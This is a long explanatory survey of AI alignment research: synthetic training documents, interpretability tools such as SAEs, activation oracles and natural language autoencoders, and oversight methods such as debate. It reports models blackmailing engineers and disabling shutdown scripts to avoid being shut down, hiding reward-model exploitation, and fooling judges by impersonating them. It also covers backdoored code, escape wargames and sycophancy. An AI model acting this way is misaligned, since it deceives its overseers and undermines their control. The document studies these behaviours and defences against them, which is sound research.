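| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. After the same chat and safety training, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time versus 34%) when both had a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Adding the good examples only near the end of training gave most of the benefit with at most a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Average scores on ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

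This kind of experiment depends on cheap compute. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or roughly $66,000 at September 2026 rental prices, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds. A model can also easily pass the test by recognising the nicer of two options, and it might still behave badly during a long task.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Anthropic's production models, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well in similar tests, but this reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the transcripts reduced it to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

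A very different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, rather than acting itself. A model rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

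Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the effect much more fragile in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They created a fictional job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents that taught it to follow a charter of fair rules, even when another choice was more profitable. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

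When asked, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a conversation would not have revealed the change. Rules that appeared in the documents but not in later examples also transferred poorly. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%.

The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic's later training rewarded the same conduct its documents encouraged, while Baines and colleagues deliberately made the later training conflict with the documents. Synthetic documents seem to influence how a model interprets ambiguous training, but they don't protect it from later training that clearly rewards something else. This limitation is serious because developers may not notice when a small part of their training data rewards bad behaviour. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading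 companies.

The format of the data may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material as chat. However, comparisons between formats can easily be unfair if the amounts of data differ. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tested ways of teaching compassion, compared a model trained on documents containing 5.12 million relevant tokens with one trained on questions and answers containing only 0.19 million.

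### Model collapse

If models write more and more of the training data, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases. They called this model collapse.

A simple statistical example shows the mechanism. Someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve's mean and variance, draws 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation on average. The expected variance is 37% of the original after 100 generations and 5% after 300. Each sample misses some of the extreme values, and later generations can't recover them.

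Most of the damage comes from discarding the original data. In the *Nature* experiments, performance declined only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was kept in each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied the effect of adding each generation's data to all the earlier data. In a simplified linear model, replacing the old data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating data kept the error below about 1.64 times its initial level, regardless of the number of generations. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

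Researchers working with synthetic documents already follow this advice. Baines and colleagues mixed theirs with an equal amount of ordinary training text, and in Tice and colleagues' main experiment, synthetic documents made up only about 1% of the total. Model collapse is therefore a manageable risk for a team that keeps its human data. Keeping that data preserves the rare cases in it, but safety teams often need cases that it doesn't include.

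### Specifications, judges and unusual situations

Models can now write labels, critiques and documents in almost any quantity. What they write depends on the specification they follow, so the content of that specification has become a scarce input. A written rule can leave hard cases open. For example, Zaremba and colleagues' human judges disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Generating more examples from an ambiguous rule doesn't settle what the rule should mean.

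The judge's errors are another limit. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a way to label reasoning steps without human labels or known answers, by spending more compute on checking. But *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers inspected 450 automatic step labels and had to correct 46, or about 10%. If errors were independent, the chance that all ten labels in a ten-step solution were correct would be about 35%.

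Average accuracy can also hide where a judge is weak. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a model to search for information and answer questions, and human reviewers agreed with 84% of an AI judge's labels. A further check measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. Many safety questions look more like judging intermediate reasoning than checking final answers.

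A program that checks a fixed condition avoids some of these errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for replacing learned judges of individual steps, which models can game, with automatic checks. Such checks work when someone can write down the condition. A program can check that an output has the right type, but not that advice to a distressed user is wise.

Using human judges instead doesn't remove the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people make errors that are biased in unknown ways and may not see everything relevant, and that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve of. Some paid raters also hand the work to chatbots, so a developer who pays for human labels may get synthetic ones. Judging work that is beyond people's ability is harder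 still, and has its own field of research.

Even a team with a good specification and a reliable judge is limited by how well its training data covers unusual situations. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail problem mainly to a gap in this coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, but the failures appeared when the model acted as an agent with access to tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model had no use for the tools. The researchers found the gap by testing a situation that the training had left out, and once they knew about it, filling it took few resources.

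## Interpretability: from hand analysis to trained explainers

Behavioural tests can expose a problem, as they did with Claude 4, without revealing its cause. Interpretability researchers look for causes in a model's internal computations. A language model produces activations for each token it processes. These are long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and researchers want to know what the numbers represent.

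### Circuits traced by hand

Early work traced circuits, sets of components that together produce one behaviour. In 2022, researchers worked out how the small model GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens, and left out much of the rest of the network. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao describes it as a very complex circuit for a simple behaviour.

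Newer tools automate part of the work. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence one another, indicated that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with a "California" one, the model answered "Sacramento".

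In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) treat this kind of intervention as the best available standard because the check is largely independent of the explanation. If the feature had not represented Texas, the swap would probably not have produced Sacramento. They also point out that each graph takes a lot of human effort and covers a single prompt. Larger models have more components and more behaviours to explain, so they take more hours of work, which cheaper chips don't reduce.

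### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to replace some of those hours with compute. A model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used, the calculation is:

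z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and W₁, W₂ and b are learned. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ and needs no human labels. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and names the latent.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. From a series of SAEs they also fitted a scaling law:

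loss = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used for the SAE, as a share of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The loss is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction.

| Compute, as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 |
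| One thousandth | 0.19 |
| All of it | 0.15 |

Ten times the compute cuts the second term by about 18%, since 10^(−0.084) is 0.82. Halving that term takes 2^(1/0.084), or nearly 4,000 times the compute. The first term doesn't shrink with more compute, perhaps because part of each activation is noise with no structure to learn. Larger target models also needed more latents to reach the same loss. The last row of the table is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that even an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would miss 15% of the variation.

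It is hard to tell how much that missing part matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, fidelity was 98.2% by a common measure. But the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the latents mean anything. An SAE with an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by storing a separate latent for each one, which would explain nothing. Feature descriptions can also be misleading. One feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated test gave the description "the word stop" a high score because the test barely penalised descriptions that were too broad.

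### Why some groups cut back in 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measuring progress mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), team leader Neel Nanda and colleagues call this a tactical mistake, because they didn't know what level of error they needed or what reducing it would let them do.

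Researchers learned more from practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on the same team, tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Linear probes, which classify an activation by computing a weighted sum of its values, did better, and they take very little compute to train.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple baselines matched SAEs on several tasks, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a related post, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

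Google DeepMind reduced its investment in SAEs but did not dismiss them. SAEs had helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal or a model's plan for a rhyme. A team that already knows which concept it wants to detect can instead collect examples of it and train a probe.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Someone still has to interpret an SAE's latents. Newer methods train one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary English, so the interpretation is also done with compute.

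Predictive concept decoders, which Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues introduced in December 2025, have two parts. An encoder compresses the target model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. Any information the decoder uses from the activations must therefore pass through concepts that people can inspect. The researchers first train the pair on activations and outputs from web text, then train the decoder to answer users' questions.

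Activation oracles, from the same month, drop the list of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations from the target model into a second copy of it, next to a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". At each placeholder token they change the copy's own activation h to:

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here v is the activation under study, rescaled to the same length as h. The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation. Any text can supply examples of the third task, so the training data is practically unlimited.

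Training an oracle took 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 H200-hours for one with 70 billion, or roughly $33 and $410 at September 2026 rental prices.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle's advantage was much smaller, 59% against 52%. In all four kinds of test, the oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods, and they usually improved as the researchers added more varied training data.

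Users soon found that oracles often invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong. Oracles could also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. Such answers reveal nothing that someone couldn't learn by reading the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already raised the related concern that such models may draw on their own knowledge instead of the activation.

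In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues described four changes to activation oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The most useful was to improve the training questions. Another model split the target's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that text. They also used text the target had written itself, supplied activations from several layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted activation.

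Together these changes raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The better questions alone accounted for about a third of the gain but led to more hallucinations, apparently because the oracle's claims became more specific. The other changes then raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal.

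Extra compute can also filter an oracle's answers. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. The filter works if the errors are scattered, but it will miss a plausible mistake that the oracle makes every time, because the ten answers will agree.

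### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using reconstruction as the training signal, as SAEs do, but with English text in place of latents.

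A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both built from copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of:

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Copies without preparation produced nonsense, so the Anthropic researchers first trained both modules on pairs of activations and summaries, which Claude had written by describing what a model reading the text might be thinking about. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

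1. The researchers collect a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each one.
3. The reconstructor predicts an activation from each explanation, and a smaller error earns a higher reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like those with the highest rewards, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

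A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. Nothing else in the objective requires readable English. In some early runs without the initial training, the explanations became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the normalised loss used for SAEs. This fraction starts at 0.3 to 0.4 and rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds 0.1, the next 0.1 takes another 9,000 steps.

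NLAs cost much more than oracles. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or about $1,900 at September rental prices. Each explanation is about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts.

### What the explanations helped auditors find

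NLAs have already helped Anthropic check models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The explanations also suggested that the model recognised some tests as tests without mentioning it.

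Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model was trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help, because they revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

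The advantage depended on the setting. When the auditor could search the original pretraining documents, it found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no obvious way to tell that an NLA was trained on the wrong layer.

### True enough to reconstruct

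The explanations contain many false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked claims from Anthropic's four public NLAs for open models against the text the target model had read, and found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of them. Yet a judge given only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

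One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the passage as revealing someone's real name, but gave three invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis". A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it indicates the right kind of passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They therefore read explanations for themes and confirm important findings by other methods. In their experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

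Part of the trouble lies in the objective. With activations scaled to length 1, the lowest achievable error for an explanation is:

2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is still zero, so the explanation gets no reward. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which rewards an explanation for narrowing down the possibilities even when the average stays the same. On three models it kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims, though it can still reward unsupported wording.

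Rewarding truth directly is difficult. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise false ones. Using this extra reward throughout training made the explanations vague. "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", for example, became "Music listing involving release or artist context". Using it only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate without making them vague. But the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the inner state of the model being explained, which auditors care about most.

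Their experiments also confirm that better reconstruction does not reliably mean more useful explanations. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users of NLAs still rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than stray errors, because reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. Editing an explanation and feeding the result back into the model gives better evidence. When Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of a half-written couplet and steered the model accordingly, the rhyme changed about half the time. This is the same kind of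 check as swapping Texas for California, but it is less reliable.

### Three views of the goal

How much these flaws matter depends on what interpretability is for. Nanda's team takes a pragmatic view and recommends choosing an objective task that stands in for a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to analyze its activations.

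Gao defends the ambitious goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. A developer who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working. Gao's team trains models with very few internal connections. The team can explain behaviours in these models with half a dozen channels and neurons, while the circuit for the 2022 behaviour, which was about as complex, had more than 1,500 channels. A person can often understand one of the new circuits in a day.

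However, these are small models built to be interpretable, and Gao accepts that the method itself can't scale to the strongest models. Every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can devise. A commenter objected that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that settling for partial understanding would make the ambitious programme hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

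Steinhardt thinks pragmatists give too little attention to how a network builds complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and may be impossible. Steinhardt would instead train AI assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone alters an activation, and design them so that people can extract what the assistants have learned. More compute and data should then produce better assistants, which fits Sutton's argument for methods that scale.

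Some critics use that argument against interpretability as a whole, saying that methods based on human insight eventually lose to scale. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that using insight doesn't have to mean building in human knowledge. For example, transformers, the networks behind language models, need a way to represent the order of words. The original scheme worked poorly on long texts, and more compute alone would not have fixed it. Researchers studied what the networks had learned and designed schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's long inputs possible.

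The example answers the general charge well, but it used a broad kind of analysis rather than circuit tracing. Potts also concedes that interpretability had done little for safety by August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Opus 4.6's language switching is a better case for the field, because the explanations led researchers to its cause, which was faulty translations.

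### The cost of checking an explanation

The main limit on interpretability research has shifted from producing explanations to checking them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that checks explanations of model behaviour by experiment. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. An AI investigator proposed that the parameter names, "max" and "min", were causing the error. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

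The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help predict such results. An AI predictor received a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs did not improve its predictions, nor did it help with the other predictors and settings they tried. The tools often picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The cause was explicit in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

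The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find secrets that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. Success on planted secrets may therefore be weak evidence of how well the tools explain behaviour that arises naturally. The result also casts doubt on the hope that reconstruction alone will teach a model to explain causes.

The evidence for Steinhardt's broader proposal is stronger. Models trained directly on the outcomes of CHIVE's experiments got better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompts not in the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results.

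A CHIVE investigation of one claim costs about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator, but checking everything an NLA can produce would be expensive. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost about $125 at $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus's output in that study. Each explanation has four or five parts, so the transcript would yield at least 40,000 claims, and investigating each one for $1 would cost $40,000. An auditor therefore has to judge which claims matter enough to check.

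Some claims have no decisive test, however much compute is available. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often, which they took as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering would have had the same effect if the model had merely represented the instructions or been disposed towards certain outputs.

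## Supervising models stronger than the supervisor

Scalable oversight is research into methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, judge the work of a stronger system. Such a supervisor might study a single answer for days and still misjudge it, as a non-mathematician might with a long proof. This is a harder problem than having too many claims to check, because an auditor in that position can at least test the important ones.

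Collecting more labels and taking the majority view corrects mistakes that a minority of labellers make, but not mistakes that most of them make. If each labeller judges an answer correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 labellers is right about 98% of the time. But if the answer has a flaw so subtle that each labeller has only a 40% chance of spotting it, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding labellers lowers that figure further. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) likewise argues that a model trained on labels cannot go beyond them "except by removing unsystematic errors".

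### How debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second model to point out the flaws. They train two models, here called Alice and Bob, on a game:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true, useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each model learns to win.

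"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare every destination. This works if both models raise their best objections and if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat that as a question for experiments.

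They also worked out what debate could achieve in theory if an algorithm replaced the human judge. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that this class is far larger than the one the judge could solve alone.

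Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are up to 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 40 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

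### The cost of being an honest debater

The judge's work in this example is easy, but Alice has to know the number of primes in every range. The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so she can do this. Real models have limited compute, and an honest debater who runs out of it may lose to a dishonest one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for a narrower class of problems. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited compute. The number of human judgements is also fixed, so people checking a contract would read the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. The protocols require models to be able to write out their reasoning in full, in steps that people could check given enough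 time.

The judge in a debate may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation with s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With about a million gates (2^20), that is 23 bits. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20-bit address of that gate, then its output and its two inputs. So in theory, the amount of judging does not limit debate. But the proof assumes that the judge always evaluates the gate correctly, which is a much safer assumption for a logic gate than for a clause in a contract.

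Writing out every step can take a lot of compute. Going back to splitting a claim into parts and debating only one of them would avoid this, but it lets a dishonest debater exploit what is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false, so that finding the false one takes more compute than Bob has. Bob may know that the argument is wrong but lose anyway because he can't say where. This problem arose unintentionally in early debate experiments.

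*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of hidden flaws in arguments by changing Bob's role in the debate. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. Alice then has to pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden the flaw so well that neither of them can find it, she cannot tell which of Bob's probabilities are wrong, and Bob wins. Bob needs only about as much compute as Alice.

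However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by making many probabilities slightly too low. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion is 90% likely, but at 99% each it is only 37% likely. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. For a large piece of code, a set of overlapping tests might provide one. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The paper's original version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects the error.

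### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate is meant to improve the judge's labels. A different approach is to accept flawed labels and hope that a strong model will learn the intended task rather than the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model standing in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
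2. They trained a large model, the student, on labels the teacher had produced.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the highest score they could expect.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%.

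On standard language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it fell as the students got larger. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does, the PGR was usually about 10%. That is discouraging because this task is the closest of the three to what alignment training requires.

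Later work traces much of the shortfall to the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and warns that a student trained too long will start to copy the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels can derail training when the new data differ from what the teacher learned on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 types of image corruption, so the PGR was negative for those types.

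PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so it is also a convenient target for AI agents doing alignment research. But calculating it requires correct labels, because the ceiling is unknown without them.

### When both sides get stronger

If compute keeps getting cheaper, a developer can afford a stronger overseer, but can also afford a stronger system that needs overseeing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how this race might go by treating oversight as a game. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. The overseer's chance of winning is:

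P = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the overseer's rating and H is its opponent's. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. In this model, each rating rises linearly with general ability, except where a system is too weak to play at all or too strong to improve further.

They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rate when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the number of steps most likely to succeed.

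| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | System being overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

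The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses gets 50%. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher figure doesn't show that it works better.

Extra compute for both sides helps oversight only if the overseer gains more from it. Suppose an overseer and its opponent are evenly matched, and both then gain 400 points of general ability. If each of those points adds 0.5 to the overseer's rating and 1 to its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the numbers are swapped, it rises to 76%. In the code game, the system being overseen gained more. Stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they weren't better at hiding them.

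The success rates generally fell as the gap in ability grew. So a developer's overseer has to keep pace with the models it supervises, or the developer has to find oversight tasks in which ability helps the overseer more. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the games are simple, the models were acting out roles from a prompt, and the measure of general ability was user votes on LMArena.

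### Debate with AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. A model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs it made no difference.

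The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked much less once there was a critic and treated its opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before relying on debate. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less compute.

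Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further by using debate to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker judge rewarded the solutions it judged correct. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions did this, and accuracy fell even as the reward rose.

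With a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Calculated in the same way as PGR, debate closed this share of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

That is only 2 percentage points of accuracy. The stability matters more, because a team without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

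Extra compute partly made up for a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy nearly to the level with the normal judge. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge. Debate took more training steps, and half of each batch went to training the critic.

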